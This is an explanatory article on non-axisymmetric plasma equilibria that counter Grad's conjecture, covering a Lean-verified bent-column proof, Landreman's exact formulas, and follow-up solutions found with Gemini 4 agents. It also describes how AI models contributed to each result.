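Bending the column and carrying the field along with it keeps the forces exactly balanced, but the field no longer has zero divergence. Bending stretches the plasma on the outside of the curve and squeezes it on the inside. A field line circling the tube passes through both regions, but the divergence is zero only if the factor by which volumes stretch stays constant along the line. The resulting error is proportional to ε. The task is to find a small shift in the field lines that removes this error without disturbing the force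 balance.

The natural tool is Newton's method, which computes the error, solves a simplified linear version of the equations for a correction, adds the correction and repeats. But each correction is rougher than the error it came from by a fixed number of derivatives, so repeated steps would eventually leave no smoothness. The Nash–Moser theorem deals with this by smoothing each correction a little before the next step. Newton's method converges fast enough to overcome the errors this smoothing introduces.

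To apply the theorem, one must solve the linear equations at the starting state and at every state near it, with bounds that hold uniformly. Most of the effort went into this step, which takes up eight of the paper's sixteen sections.

The linear equations at first have too many solutions, because relabelling the points of the plasma changes the unknowns without changing anything physical. Extra conditions on the labels and on the outer boundary remove this freedom. The next step splits the unknowns into waves along the column, with n waves per field period, so that n = 0 is the axisymmetric part. For each n, the cross-section divides into a small cap around the axis, of radius roughly 1/n, and the ring-shaped region outside it. Inside the cap, the equations resemble those for a vibrating drumhead and have explicit solutions when the cross-section is a circle. Outside the cap, one can treat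 the equations as an evolution outwards from the axis, with starting values taken from the solution in the cap.

Three kinds of behaviour occur outside the cap, and each needs its own estimate. One part behaves like two coupled oscillators. The proof has to bound the oscillators together, because their speeds become equal when the ellipse becomes a circle, and separate estimates would break down there. Another part can grow in proportion to the radius. The rest is elliptic, like the Grad–Shafranov equation.

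To control the growth, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used an unusual measure of a function's size. On the axis, the wave with frequency n must be smaller than about e^(−σ₀n), for some fixed positive σ₀. At radius r, this bound loosens to about e^(−(σ₀−γr)n), where γ is a positive constant smaller than both σ₀ and 1. A solution can therefore grow outwards at a limited rate and still count as small. In the rescaled equations, this loosening acts like friction that is strongest at high frequencies.

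The tilting of the ellipses also mixes waves of different frequencies. At high frequencies the mixing is weak enough to handle as a convergent series of corrections. This leaves a finite number of low frequencies, which can be handled by comparing with an ellipse of constant tilt.

With these bounds, the Nash–Moser theorem gives a solution for every ε below some threshold, and the solution differs from the bent column by at most a constant times ε. Setting ε = 1/N gives one field period of the final plasma. The result therefore covers every N beyond a certain point but no small ones.

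### Closing the ring and finding its symmetries

N copies of the bent period, placed end to end, form a ring of radius NL. A small correction cannot make distant parts of the plasma overlap. The correction repeats N times round the ring, so it varies N times faster with the angle than with ζ. But the ring's radius is also proportional to N, so a displacement along the ring shifts the angle by an amount proportional to 1/N, and the two factors cancel.

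It can be hard to prove that a solution lacks symmetry without a formula for it, so the proof uses only the pressure very close to the magnetic axis. There, the pressure contours in each cross-section are small ellipses. The Newton corrections can change how steeply the pressure falls but not the shape or tilt of these ellipses. At toroidal angle φ, the tilt is exactly α(Nφ), given by the same formula as in the straight column.

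Any symmetry of the plasma must map the magnetic axis to itself and the small ellipses to one another. A motion that preserves a circle can rotate it by some angle, reverse its direction, turn it upside down, or do any combination of these.

Turning the plasma upside down changes the sign of every tilt, so an average tilt of 30 degrees becomes −30 degrees. The averages before and after could match only if α₀ were a multiple of 90 degrees, and Gómez-Serrano and colleagues chose an α₀ that is not. This excludes both reflection in the horizontal plane and the half-turn of stellarator symmetry. For motions that keep the plasma upright, the term cos ζ has to match its shifted copy, so the shift must be a whole number of field periods, which excludes axisymmetry. Reversing the direction round the ring changes the sign of sin 2ζ, which excludes reflection in a vertical plane and leaves only the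 N rotations.

The same comparison shows that the equilibria in this family are not isolated. If two of them were copies of each other, their tilts would match, but the coefficients of sin 2ζ agree only if both have the same λ. Trimming the outer layers of the plasma would also produce a slightly different equilibrium in a trivial way, but it cannot explain this difference because it does not change the ellipses near the axis.

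### What these plasmas lack

The solutions are unusual examples of confined plasma. In the straight column, the magnetic field is zero on the axis and its strength grows in proportion to distance along any direction away from it. The field in the finished ring is also zero on the axis. The pressure is highest where there is no magnetic field. The 2020 formulation explicitly allows this, but a particle near the axis would not follow the tight spirals on which magnetic confinement depends.

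Every field line closes after one turn the short way round the ring, so the rotational transform is infinite. Such a field requires a current flowing through the plasma around the ring, as in a tokamak.

N also has to be large, and the proof gives no numerical value for the threshold N₀, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a solution with as few field periods as Wendelstein 7-X, which has five. With L fixed, a larger N also makes the ring wider while the tube stays about as thick, so the plasma looks more and more like a bicycle tyre. A designer also can't specify the plasma's outer surface because, as Enciso and colleagues note, the construction produces it.

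Unlike Landreman's, these equilibria can't be written down as formulas. The bent column is an explicit approximation with an error of order 1/N, but the exact solution is the limit of an infinite sequence of corrections to it.

### The Lean certification

The proof is long and many of its estimates depend on one another, so it is hard for a referee to check line by line. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues therefore also published a version for Lean 4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a few stated axioms. The Lean version covers the whole main theorem: the equations, the boundary condition, the nested tori, the zero field on the axis, the exact list of symmetries, and the family with its non-isolated members.

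Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. A definition of "equilibrium" with a condition missing could make the theorem far easier to prove than it looks. So the authors put the statement in its own file, which imports only Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and defines everything else it needs. The theorem takes eight lines, but it depends on several dozen definitions, and most of the paper's last section goes through them one at a time.

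Some of the definitions close specific loopholes. One prevents a proof from using one field in the equations and a different one to compare members of the family. Another tests every rigid motion of space for symmetry, including reflections, and allows the field to reverse. The definition of nested surfaces requires a single smooth map that sweeps out all the tori and ends at the plasma's boundary, which is stronger than requiring each surface to be a torus.

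The file with the statement uses Lean's placeholder for missing proofs, and a companion file supplies the proofs. The authors checked the companion file with Lean 4.33.1. It depends on three axioms, all standard in Lean: one treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another is the axiom of choice, and the third governs declaring different objects to be the same. There are no special assumptions about plasmas or differential equations.

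This makes an error in the estimates very unlikely. Lean does not verify that the theorem contradicts Grad's conjecture, because the conjecture is not in the file. That step is the short comparison of symmetries above, which anyone can check by hand.

### What the AI models did

By the authors' account, people formulated the problem and drew up a roadmap for the proof in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, then filled in technical details and wrote the Lean code. Later models helped finish the Lean verification and proofread the paper.

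The idea of bending a straight column fits in a paragraph, but the technical bounds that make it work fill half the paper. The account doesn't quantify how much of that half came from the models, and a disclosure statement could hardly do so. It describes a collaboration in which mathematicians chose the approach and the models did much of the technical work. About two months passed between the roadmap and the published theorem, and the paper was out before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

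The Lean check matters more because models wrote part of the argument. A language model can produce a plausible estimate that contains a mistake, and it can make the same kind of mistake in Lean code. But Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so readers can verify the result without trusting the models or the authors' description of what the models did.

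## What do the first exact formulas look like?

Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, published two families of exact asymmetric equilibria in the same month as the bent-column proof. Their fields and pressures consist of elementary functions such as square roots, sines and cosines, so anyone can evaluate them at a point or check them by differentiating. These equilibria come closer than the bent columns to what a stellarator needs, because the field is nonzero everywhere, the rotational transform ι is finite and two field periods are enough. In one family, ι equals 2 on every flux surface. In the other, ι varies from surface to surface, which complicates the formulas but makes the family stronger evidence against Grad's conjecture.

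### A field made by stretching

To write down the family with ι = 2, choose a number ε between 0 and 1. It measures the departure from axisymmetry and has nothing to do with the curvature ε of the bent column. Set a = √(1+ε) and b = √(1−ε). The magnetic field at the point (x, y, z) is

B_x = [2zx − (a/b)Fy]/s,  B_y = [2zy + (b/a)Fx]/s,  B_z = 1 − s

with the abbreviations

s = x²/a² + y²/b²,  F = √(1 − (1−s)² − 4z²)

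and the pressure is

p = p_a − 2ψ,  ψ = (x² + y² + 4z² + |B|² − 2 + ε²)/4

where p_a is again the pressure on the magnetic axis. The formulas hold wherever the expression under the square root in F is positive. This excludes the vertical line through the hole, where s is zero, so the division by s causes no trouble.

When ε = 0, a = b = 1, s = R², and the field is the axisymmetric Solov'ev equilibrium from the start of this account. The terms with F give the part of the field that runs the long way around the ring, and the other terms give the part that runs the short way.

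For most equilibria the magnetic tension is a complicated function of position, but in this Solov'ev field, as in the straight column of tilting ellipses, it acts like a spring:

(B·∇)B = −(x, y, 4z)

The vertical part is quick to check by again following a point along a field line, with the tension as its acceleration. The point's distance R from the vertical axis changes at the rate B_R = 2z/R, so its vertical velocity, B_z = 1 − R², changes at the rate −2R × 2z/R = −4z. The horizontal part takes a few more lines, and everything cancels except a pull of size R towards the vertical axis. The point therefore moves like a weight on three separate springs, one for each direction, with the vertical spring four times as stiff as the others.

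Landreman's asymmetric field is a stretched copy of this one. Multiply all distances in the x direction by a and all distances in the y direction by b, leave the heights alone, and let the field arrows stretch along with the space around them. If B⁰ is the axisymmetric field, the new field at (x, y, z) is

B = (a B⁰_x, b B⁰_y, B⁰_z), with B⁰ evaluated at (x/a, y/b, z)

Writing this out gives exactly the three components above.

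### Why the stretched field is still in balance

The divergence is the sum of three rates of change, one for each direction. In the x direction, the field component is now a times as large, but it varies over distances a times as long, so its rate of change is the same as before. The factor b cancels in the same way in the y direction. All three terms keep their old values, so their sum is still zero.

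The stretch also leaves the formula for the tension unchanged. It multiplies the x coordinate of a point moving along a field line by a, so it multiplies the point's acceleration in that direction by a too. Before the stretch, that acceleration was minus the x coordinate, so it still is afterward. The same holds for y and b. The tension at each point of space is therefore −(x, y, 4z), whatever the value of ε.

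Force balance then follows from the identity that splits the magnetic force. The tension equals −∇Q, with Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2, so the whole magnetic force is

(∇×B)×B = −∇(Q + |B|²/2)

A pressure can balance any force that is a gradient. Here that pressure p is a constant minus Q + |B|²/2, which is the pressure formula above with the constants rearranged.

Most axisymmetric equilibria would fail at this last step. Stretching by unequal factors multiplies the x and y parts of the tension by different amounts. If the pull in the x direction also depends on y, the result is generally not a gradient, so no pressure could balance it. With separate springs, each part of the tension depends only on its own coordinate, so the stretched tension is still a gradient and a pressure can balance it.

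### New flux surfaces from old field lines

Stretching changes which field lines share a flux surface, so the new surfaces are not stretched copies of the old ones. The moving point has energy Q + |B|²/2, where Q is the energy stored in the springs and |B|²/2 is the energy of motion. The pressure is a constant minus this energy, so a flux surface consists of field lines with equal energy. Stretching multiplies the energy of the x motion by 1 + ε and that of the y motion by 1 − ε. Two field lines that had equal energies before the stretch therefore usually have different energies afterwards, which puts them on different flux surfaces.

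This regrouping is possible only because every field line closes on itself. If a single line passed close to every point of a surface, stretching the line would carry the whole surface with it.

Landreman gives each field line a pair of labels (u, v), which one can picture as a point in a disk of radius 1/2. In the axisymmetric case, the lines on one flux surface form a circle around the centre of the disk. For other values of ε,

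ψ = (u + ε/2)² + v²

so the circles move sideways by ε/2. The line at their new centre is the magnetic axis. Before the stretch, this line looked like an ellipse from above, short in the x direction and long in the y direction. Stretching turns it into a circle of radius √(1−ε²), along which the height varies as (ε/2) sin 2φ. The axis therefore has two crests and two troughs, like the edge of a saddle.

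The disk also limits the size of the plasma. At its rim F is zero, so the field no longer runs round the ring and the formulas stop being smooth. If the plasma ends at ψ = δ, its outermost circle has radius √δ. That circle has to stay inside the rim, so δ must be less than (1−ε)²/4. A more asymmetric plasma therefore has to be thinner.

### Three oscillators and a rotational transform of 2

With a spring in each direction, the motion along a field line obeys

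x″ = −x,  y″ = −y,  z″ = −4z

where each prime is a derivative with respect to time. These are harmonic oscillators with frequencies 1, 1 and 2. After a time of 2π, x and y have each completed one cycle and z has completed two, so the point is back where it started. Seen from above, it has gone once round an ellipse, which is one trip the long way round the torus.

This explains why ι = 2 for the Solov'ev field, where ε = 0. There the distance from the vertical axis follows

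R² = 1 + 2u cos 2t + 2v sin 2t

so R² also oscillates at frequency 2, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the height. The point therefore circles the magnetic axis twice per trip.

Landreman extends this to asymmetric plasmas by increasing ε gradually from zero. A given field line still closes after one trip, so the number of times it winds round the axis must be a whole number. That number can't change gradually, and it could jump only if the line crossed the magnetic axis, where ψ is zero. The line stays at the same positive ψ throughout, so ι stays at 2.

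The Hamada condition holds too because, as Issan and colleagues point out, every field line takes the same time, 2π, to close.

### A worked example

Landreman illustrates the family with ε = 1/2 and δ = 1/64. The stretch factors are then a ≈ 1.225 and b ≈ 0.707, and the largest allowed δ is 1/16. The magnetic axis has a radius of √(3/4), or about 0.866, and rises and falls by 0.25. An ordinary ring with the same radius and volume would have a tube of radius 1/8, about a seventh of the ring's radius.

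The point (0.866, 0, 0) lies on the magnetic axis. There s = 1/2 and F ≈ 0.866, and the formulas give a field of (0, 0.866, 0.5). This field has a strength of exactly 1 and points 30 degrees above the horizontal. Putting these numbers into the formula for ψ gives zero, as it should on the axis.

The rotational transform is also easy to see in this example. The axis and one of the field lines on the plasma's edge are

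Axis: x = 0.866 cos t,  y = 0.866 sin t,  z = 0.25 sin 2t

Edge line: x = 1.061 cos t,  y = 0.791 sin t,  z = 0.125 sin 2t

The edge line starts outside the axis, at 1.061 compared with 0.866 for the axis. It is below the axis an eighth of the way round, and inside it, at 0.791, a quarter of the way round. It then passes above the axis and is outside again at the halfway point. The line therefore makes one full turn the short way in half a trip, or two turns per trip.

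The asymmetry is large. In the horizontal plane z = 0, the plasma extends from 0.612 to 1.061 along the x axis but only from 0.791 to 0.935 along the y axis, so it is about three times as wide along x. This difference also rules out mirror symmetry. The saddle-shaped axis has only two mirror planes, the vertical ones halfway between the x and y axes, and reflection in either would swap the wide and narrow sections. The remaining symmetries are the half-turn about the vertical axis, which gives the two field periods, and stellarator symmetry. De Lacy and Sato likewise count both of Landreman's families as smooth counterexamples to the 2020 conjecture.

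If the pressure falls to zero at the edge, the average pressure over the plasma is δ, or 1/64. The average of |B|² is 1 − ε²/2 + δ, or 57/64. The magnetic pressure is half of |B|², so beta is 2/57, or about 3.5%.

### The family with sheared rotational transform

The sheared family takes longer to derive. Issan and colleagues explain that Landreman assumed a field that varies as a sine wave in the vertical direction. The horizontal part of the field keeps its strength but turns by a constant angle λ per unit of height. This assumption fixes how everything depends on z, so force balance reduces to an equation in x and y alone, which has an exact solution.

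The axisymmetric member of the family gives an idea of the result. Setting ε = 0 in Landreman's formulas gives

B_R = sin(λz) cos(R²−S)/(2R),  B_φ = cos(λz) cos(R²−S)/(2R),  B_z = −cos(λz) sin(R²−S)/λ

where S is now a positive number, not the half-turn of stellarator symmetry. At height zero the horizontal field points straight round the ring, and above and below it tilts outwards or inwards. The magnetic axis is the circle of radius √S at height zero.

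For an asymmetric plasma, ellipses replace the circles of constant R. They share two foci, at x = 0 and y = ±√ε. In these elliptic coordinates, σ labels the ellipse and an angle gives the position along it. The magnetic axis is the ellipse σ = S at height zero. This family has no upper limit on ε, but the formulas break down on the straight segment between the foci, so the plasma has to surround that segment without touching it.

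The flux surfaces and pressure have a simple form even here:

ψ = [sin²(λz) + (λB_z)²]/2,  p = p_a − ψ/λ²

On each flux surface, the pair of values sin(λz) and λB_z therefore traces a circle. The parameter λ sets the plasma's height and affects its pressure, but ι doesn't depend on it.

On the magnetic axis, the rotational transform is

ι = √(4S² + ε²) × the average of 1/cosh(½ ε sin 2ζ)

with the average taken over all values of the angle ζ along the ellipse. Landreman's example has ε = 2, S = 1 and δ = 1/200. The square root is then 2.828 and the average 0.8086, which gives ι ≈ 2.2869. Away from the axis there is no closed formula for ι, although there is one for the field, and numerical integration along field lines gives 2.2878 at the edge. The axis in this example is about 2.4 times as long as it is wide.

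### Why shear matters for Grad's argument

Grad's doubts came from the divisor ιm − n in the formula for the parallel current. If ι is 2 everywhere, this divisor is a whole number, so it is either zero or at least 1 in size. The stretched family therefore has no divisors that are tiny but not zero. It also has only closed field lines, so it has no bearing on the narrower version of the conjecture.

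When the field has shear, some surfaces have closed field lines while neighbouring surfaces have lines that never close, and some divisors are arbitrarily close to zero. The pressure still falls steadily, with no flat steps. Its derivative with respect to ψ is −1/λ² on every surface, and its gradient is zero only on the magnetic axis.

This works because of the vertical motion. For a point moving along a field line at a speed equal to the field strength, Landreman's formula for the tension gives

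(λz)″ = −sin(λz) cos(λz)

which is the equation of a pendulum hanging at an angle of 2λz from the vertical. A pendulum's period depends only on how far it swings. On a given flux surface, every field line swings equally far, because sin(λz) always has the same largest value, √(2ψ). Each full swing is one turn the short way round the torus. On a rational surface, all the lines make the same number of turns before they close, so they all take the same time, and the Hamada condition holds.

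Issan and colleagues give this proof in terms of the integral for one poloidal turn, the same integral that gives a pendulum's period. The integral depends only on ψ, so the result covers every rational surface and all values of ε, S and λ. Grad's argument seemed to require infinitely many separate coincidences, one for each rational surface, but a single property of this field produces them all. The divisors still reach zero, but the part of the cross-field current that they divide goes to zero with them, so the current stays finite, as it must for a smooth field.

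The published example's one weakness is that it contains none of the resonances that worry stellarator designers most, those where ι is a simple fraction. Blickhan, Stratton and Kaptanoglu (2025), in *MRX*, a since-revised paper on an equilibrium code, describe the shear in Landreman's solutions as very low. In the example, ι changes by only 0.04% from axis to edge, and the simplest fraction in that range is 167/73. The lack of simple fractions makes no mathematical difference, and other parameter values can bring them in. For instance, raising S from 1 to about 1.18 with the same ε raises ι on the axis to 5/2, and the Hamada condition holds there too.

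### How much freedom the formulas leave

Imbert-Gérard and colleagues noted in 2019 that an equilibrium can avoid flattening its pressure at rational surfaces only if the shape of its boundary is restricted. Landreman's families allow only a narrow range of shapes. Apart from the edge pressure and the overall scale, a designer can adjust ε and δ in the stretched family, and also S and λ in the sheared one. The formulas then determine the plasma's shape, and the pressure always falls in proportion to ψ. Every member has two field periods. In *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026), Issan, José and colleagues later removed this restriction for fields with closed lines.

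Both families connect smoothly to axisymmetric plasmas as ε shrinks to zero, so they are families in the sense of Grad's 1985 statement. A stellarator experiment usually starts instead from the vacuum field of its coils and adds pressure by heating the plasma. Bhattacharjee, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact analytic anisotropic three-dimensional equilibria with nested magnetic surfaces, confined drift orbits* that nobody has shown how to connect Landreman's solutions to a nonzero vacuum field while keeping the plasma's shape fixed.

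### GPT-6 Astra Pro's part, and the checks

According to the paper's acknowledgements, Landreman found the solutions using GPT-6 Astra Pro, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the model also drafted parts of the manuscript. Landreman then confirmed all the equations by hand. OpenAI reported in the model's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

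The acknowledgement does not describe the prompts, the number of failed attempts or how long the search took, so it is unclear who first thought of stretching a Solov'ev field, or of a field that turns steadily with height. The wording gives the model a larger role than the models had in the bent-column proof, because here the central discovery came out of work with the model.

The result is also much easier to check than the bent-column proof. Checking the field and pressure only requires differentiating the formulas and substituting them into the two equilibrium equations, which a student can do on paper for the stretched family. Showing that the surfaces are nested tori takes more care, because two different sets of labels might describe the same point in space. Landreman rules this out for both families and shows that the change from labels to positions is smooth and that the factor by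 which it scales volumes is never zero. In the stretched family, this factor is ab everywhere.

Landreman also published scripts that compare the formulas with equilibria computed numerically. Blickhan and colleagues separately tested the sheared example by transferring the exact field to a series of computational meshes and measuring how far the forces were from balancing. With their more accurate representation of the field, the squared error fell from 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ on the coarsest mesh to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ on the finest. If the formulas had contained a mistake, the error would have stopped shrinking at some point, however fine the mesh. Issan and colleagues rederived both families as special cases of more general ones, but Landreman co-authored that paper, so the check is not fully independent.

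They started from the open questions listed at the end of Landreman's paper, including whether exact solutions can exist without stellarator symmetry.

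## What did Gemini 4 find, and what took hours?

Gemini 4 agents found how to add one adjustable number to each of Landreman's two families of exact solutions. When that number is not zero, the plasma lacks stellarator symmetry. Issan and colleagues presented the new formulas in a paper dated 7 October 2026. The "hours" in the news reports come from one sentence near the end of the paper, about how soon promising candidates for the formulas appeared.

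Landreman had ended the September paper with a list of open questions. Do similar solutions exist with other numbers of field periods, or with a constant irrational rotational transform? Are there exact formulas for asymmetric vacuum fields with nested flux surfaces? Can an asymmetric equilibrium have exact quasisymmetry, a hidden symmetry in the field strength that keeps trapped particles confined? Another question was whether there are explicit solutions without stellarator symmetry, which would help test the parts of computer codes that handle such fields. Issan and colleagues answered this question. Mathematicians already knew that such equilibria exist, because the bent columns of Gómez-Serrano and colleagues also lack stellarator symmetry, but nobody had written a formula for one.

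### The model and the software

Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose AI model, not one built for fusion. It is the first model of Google's Gemini 4 generation (Moon, 2026, *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*). Kavukcuoglu introduced it on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence. When Google released it on 13 October, he listed scientists among its intended users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) advertises "frontier reasoning and agentic coding".

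An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps. It makes a plan, writes and runs programs, reads the output and decides what to do next. Antigravity is Google's platform for running such agents. It was launched for software developers, and its agents use a code editor, a command line and a web browser to plan, carry out and verify tasks (Google, 2025). Version 2.0 is a separate application for managing several agents in parallel, according to Google's guide.

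Tools made for programmers suit this kind of mathematics well because guesses are quick to check. An agent can guess a formula for a magnetic field, have a computer algebra program differentiate it, and find out within seconds whether the forces balance.

Issan and colleagues write that "Gemini 4" ran as the team of agents and that "Gemini 4 Argon" helped with the manuscript and the checking code. Both names probably refer to Argon, because it was the first Gemini 4 model, although the paper does not specify which version the agents ran on. The paper is dated six days before the public release, so the researchers had early access. All four authors except Landreman list Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Subscribers to Google's Ultra plan can now use the same combination of Argon and Antigravity, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of the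 company's post.

### Adding a term that is odd in height

Landreman's stretched family, with ι = 2, starts from an axisymmetric plasma whose lower half mirrors its upper half, because the function describing its flux surfaces contains the height Z only as Z². Stretching the plasma sideways breaks the axisymmetry but preserves the stellarator symmetry.

Issan and colleagues added a term before stretching. It is odd in height, meaning that it changes sign between the upper and lower halves. Their magnetic field corresponds to the starting function

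Ψ = (R² − 1)²/4 + Z² + τ₀R²Z

where τ₀ is a number between −1 and 1.

This is still an equilibrium, which is easy to check. In the Grad–Shafranov equation, the new term adds 2τ₀Z through the second derivative in R and subtracts 2τ₀Z through the first derivative divided by R, and its second derivative in Z is zero. The left side therefore stays at 2R² + 2, and the old choices of pressure and I as functions of Ψ still solve the equation. But the cross-sections of the flux surfaces now slant, and the magnetic axis is a wider circle, which sits lower if τ₀ is positive.

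The next step is the stretch, which worked for Landreman because the magnetic tension acts like a separate spring in each direction. The extra term could easily have spoiled this. Instead, with Ω = √(1 − τ₀²), a point that follows a field line at a speed equal to the field strength obeys

x″ = −Ω²x,  y″ = −Ω²y,  z″ = −4Ω²z − 2τ₀

All three springs are weaker by the same factor, and there is now a constant vertical pull of size 2τ₀. The pull moves the resting height to −τ₀/(2Ω²) without changing the rate of oscillation, just as gravity makes a weight on a spring hang lower but bob at the same rate.

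A sideways stretch does not affect a vertical pull, and the horizontal springs are still separate, so Landreman's argument for the force balance carries over. The stretched field is

B_x = [(2z + τ₀s)x − (a/b)Fy]/s

B_y = [(2z + τ₀s)y + (b/a)Fx]/s

B_z = 1 − s − 2τ₀z

with F = √(1 − (1−s)² − 4z² − 4τ₀sz), and with a, b and s defined as before. Setting τ₀ to zero removes every new term and returns Landreman's formulas.

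The symmetry fails in the vertical component, B_z. Stellarator symmetry requires B_z to be the same at (x, y, z) and (x, −y, −z). Between these two points, s stays the same because it contains only squares of x and y, but the term −2τ₀z changes sign. If τ₀ = 0.5, for example, B_z is 0.9 − s at z = 0.1 and 1.1 − s at the partner point, where z = −0.1.

This test alone doesn't prove that the symmetry is gone, because a perfectly symmetric plasma would also fail it after moving down a little, and this plasma has moved down. The shape of the magnetic axis does prove it. Seen from above, the axis is an ellipse when τ₀ is not zero, so the only possible horizontal lines for a half-turn are the ellipse's long and short axes. A half-turn also swaps crests and troughs, so the nearest crest on one side of the line would have to be as far away as the nearest trough on the other side. For ε = τ₀ = 0.5,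 measured as angles at the centre, the crest is about 26 degrees from the long axis and the trough about 56 degrees. For the short axis, the angles are about 64 and 34 degrees. Moving the plasma cannot remove these differences, so the symmetry is gone.

Other properties do not change. The plasma still looks the same after a half-turn about the vertical axis, so it has two field periods. The vertical motion still has twice the frequency of the horizontal motion, which keeps ι at 2 on every surface. Every field line closes after the same time, 2π/Ω, so the Hamada condition holds.

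### One plasma before and after

Keeping ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/64 from Landreman's worked example and raising τ₀ from 0 to 0.5 gives Ω² = 0.75. The magnetic axis becomes

x = 1.118 cos ζ,  y = 0.957 sin ζ,  z = −0.333 + 0.25 sin(2ζ + 30°)

as ζ runs from 0 to 360 degrees. It still rises and falls by 0.25, but about a lower level, and the crests have moved round the ring. At ζ = 0 the axis passes through the point (1.118, 0, −0.208). The formulas give a field of (0, 0.829, 0.375) there and a value of zero for ψ, as they should on the axis.

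Issan and colleagues also give formulas for the volume V and for beta, written here for a pressure that falls to zero at the edge:

V = 2π²√(1 − ε²) δ/Ω³

beta = (2δ/Ω²) / (1 − Ω²ε²/2 + δ/Ω²)

The volume grows by a factor of about 1.54, from 0.267 to 0.411. Beta rises from 2/57 (about 3.5%) to 4/89 (about 4.5%) because the pressure difference between axis and edge, 2δ/Ω², increases by a third, while the average of |B|² increases by only 4%.

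This doesn't mean the plasma is better, because the same δ corresponds to different amounts of plasma in the two cases. Landreman's original also reaches a beta of 4.5% when δ increases from 1/64 to about 1/50. The extra term does allow a thicker plasma, since it raises the largest allowed δ from 0.0625 to about 0.098. Changing the sign of τ₀ moves the plasma up instead of down and shifts the crests around the ring in the opposite direction, but it doesn't change the volume or beta.

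### A constant that becomes complex

The sheared family needed a different idea. Landreman had reduced force balance to an equation in x and y whose solution contains a constant of integration, a number the equation does not determine. Landreman chose a real number, which sets the position S of the magnetic axis. Issan and colleagues let the constant be complex, with an imaginary part τ₁, which changes −S to −S + iτ₁ in one place in the formulas.

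The field still makes physical sense when the constant is complex, because Landreman's formulas already use complex numbers to write two horizontal components as one number. The real part is the component along x, and the imaginary part is the component along y. Both are real numbers whatever the constant is.

The proof of force balance also remains valid because it depends on the identity sin² + cos² = 1, which holds for complex numbers as well as real ones. Setting τ₁ to zero recovers Landreman's solution.

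The effect is easiest to see in the axisymmetric case, ε = 0. At height zero, the horizontal field is

B_R = sinh τ₁ sin(R² − S)/(2R),  B_φ = cosh τ₁ cos(R² − S)/(2R)

If τ₁ = 0, B_R is zero and the horizontal field points straight round the ring. A positive τ₁ makes it point slightly outwards just outside the magnetic axis and slightly inwards just inside it. Because the flux surfaces follow the field, their cross-sections tilt.

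When ε is not zero, the tilt varies round the ring. It depends on the quantity

ν = ½ε sin 2ζ + τ₁

where ζ is the angle along the ellipse. In Landreman's solution, ν averages to zero. The cross-sections lean one way in one quarter of the ring and equally far the other way in the next, and they stand upright where the plasma crosses the x and y axes. Adding τ₁ upsets this balance, so those upright sections tilt too. A half-turn about either axis would reverse their tilt, so the plasma has lost its stellarator symmetry. The magnetic axis itself does not move. It stays the same flat ellipse at height zero, in contrast with the stretched family, where τ₀ changes its shape.

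The new parameter also changes the rotational transform. On the magnetic axis, the formula that Issan and colleagues give for the winding of a field line simplifies to

ι = √(4S² + ε²) × the average of 1/cosh(½ε sin 2ζ + τ₁)

Their example has ε = 1.2 and S = 1.4, which gives ι on the axis as about 2.80 for τ₁ = 0, 2.56 for τ₁ = 0.5 and 1.99 for τ₁ = 1. Changing the sign of τ₁ doesn't change ι.

In the axisymmetric formulas, ι falls because the field round the ring is stronger by a factor of cosh τ₁. The vertical motion along a field line still follows the pendulum equation from Landreman's solution, which does not contain τ₁, so one turn the short way round takes as long as before. The field line travels farther round the ring in that time, so it makes fewer short turns per trip round the ring.

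Away from the axis there is no simple formula, so Issan and colleagues followed field lines numerically out to an edge at δ = 0.14. They found that τ₁ can reverse the shear, since the rotational transform ι rises from the axis to the edge when τ₁ is near 0 but falls at larger values, positive or negative. The winding formula contains the factor 1/√(cosh²ν − 2ψ), which tends to raise ι towards the edge, where ψ is larger. As τ₁ grows, cosh²ν becomes so large that subtracting 2ψ hardly matters, and other factors lower ι towards the edge.

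The Hamada condition still holds, for the same reason as in Landreman's solution. As τ₁ increases from 0.5 to 1, ι on the axis passes through 5/2, the kind of simple fraction that Landreman's published example lacks.

The plasma's volume and beta shrink as τ₁ moves away from zero, whereas τ₀ has the opposite effect. According to Issan and colleagues, a larger τ₁ squeezes the cross-sections and strengthens the magnetic field.

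### What the hours cover

Issan and colleagues describe their use of AI in one paragraph. Gemini 4 Argon ran as "a small team of agents" in Antigravity. The agents received Landreman's paper and a list of the open questions it raised. They proposed the generalised solutions, and "promising candidates appeared within hours." Argon also helped draft the manuscript and wrote code to check the results symbolically and numerically.

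The four authors chose the problem and steered the agents. They ran several rounds of adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find mistakes, but they do not say whether the reviewers were people or other agents. They independently rederived every result and checked it with computer algebra. They also refined the interpretation and rewrote the manuscript, and they take full responsibility for it.

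The hours are the time it took to reach promising candidates, which are formulas that may still turn out to be wrong, incomplete or already known. The account lists the reviews, the second derivation and the rewriting separately, without times. It is unclear whether the early candidates were already the two published families or rougher versions of them.

The hours do not include the earlier work that the agents built on. Before they started, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had disproved Grad's conjecture, and Landreman had found the two original families and posed the follow-up question that the agents answered. Udinmwen put "just a few hours" next to the 59-year-old conjecture, but that was the time spent on the follow-up question.

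Landreman's paper appeared in September and the Google team's on 7 October, so the whole project took a few weeks at most if the team started from the published version of Landreman's paper. It may have begun earlier, since Landreman worked on both projects and could have shared a draft.

Issan and colleagues do not report the prompts, the number of agents, the failed attempts, the cost or the total time. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* lists Argon's introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Nobody can calculate the cost of the result from these prices without knowing how much text the agents processed.

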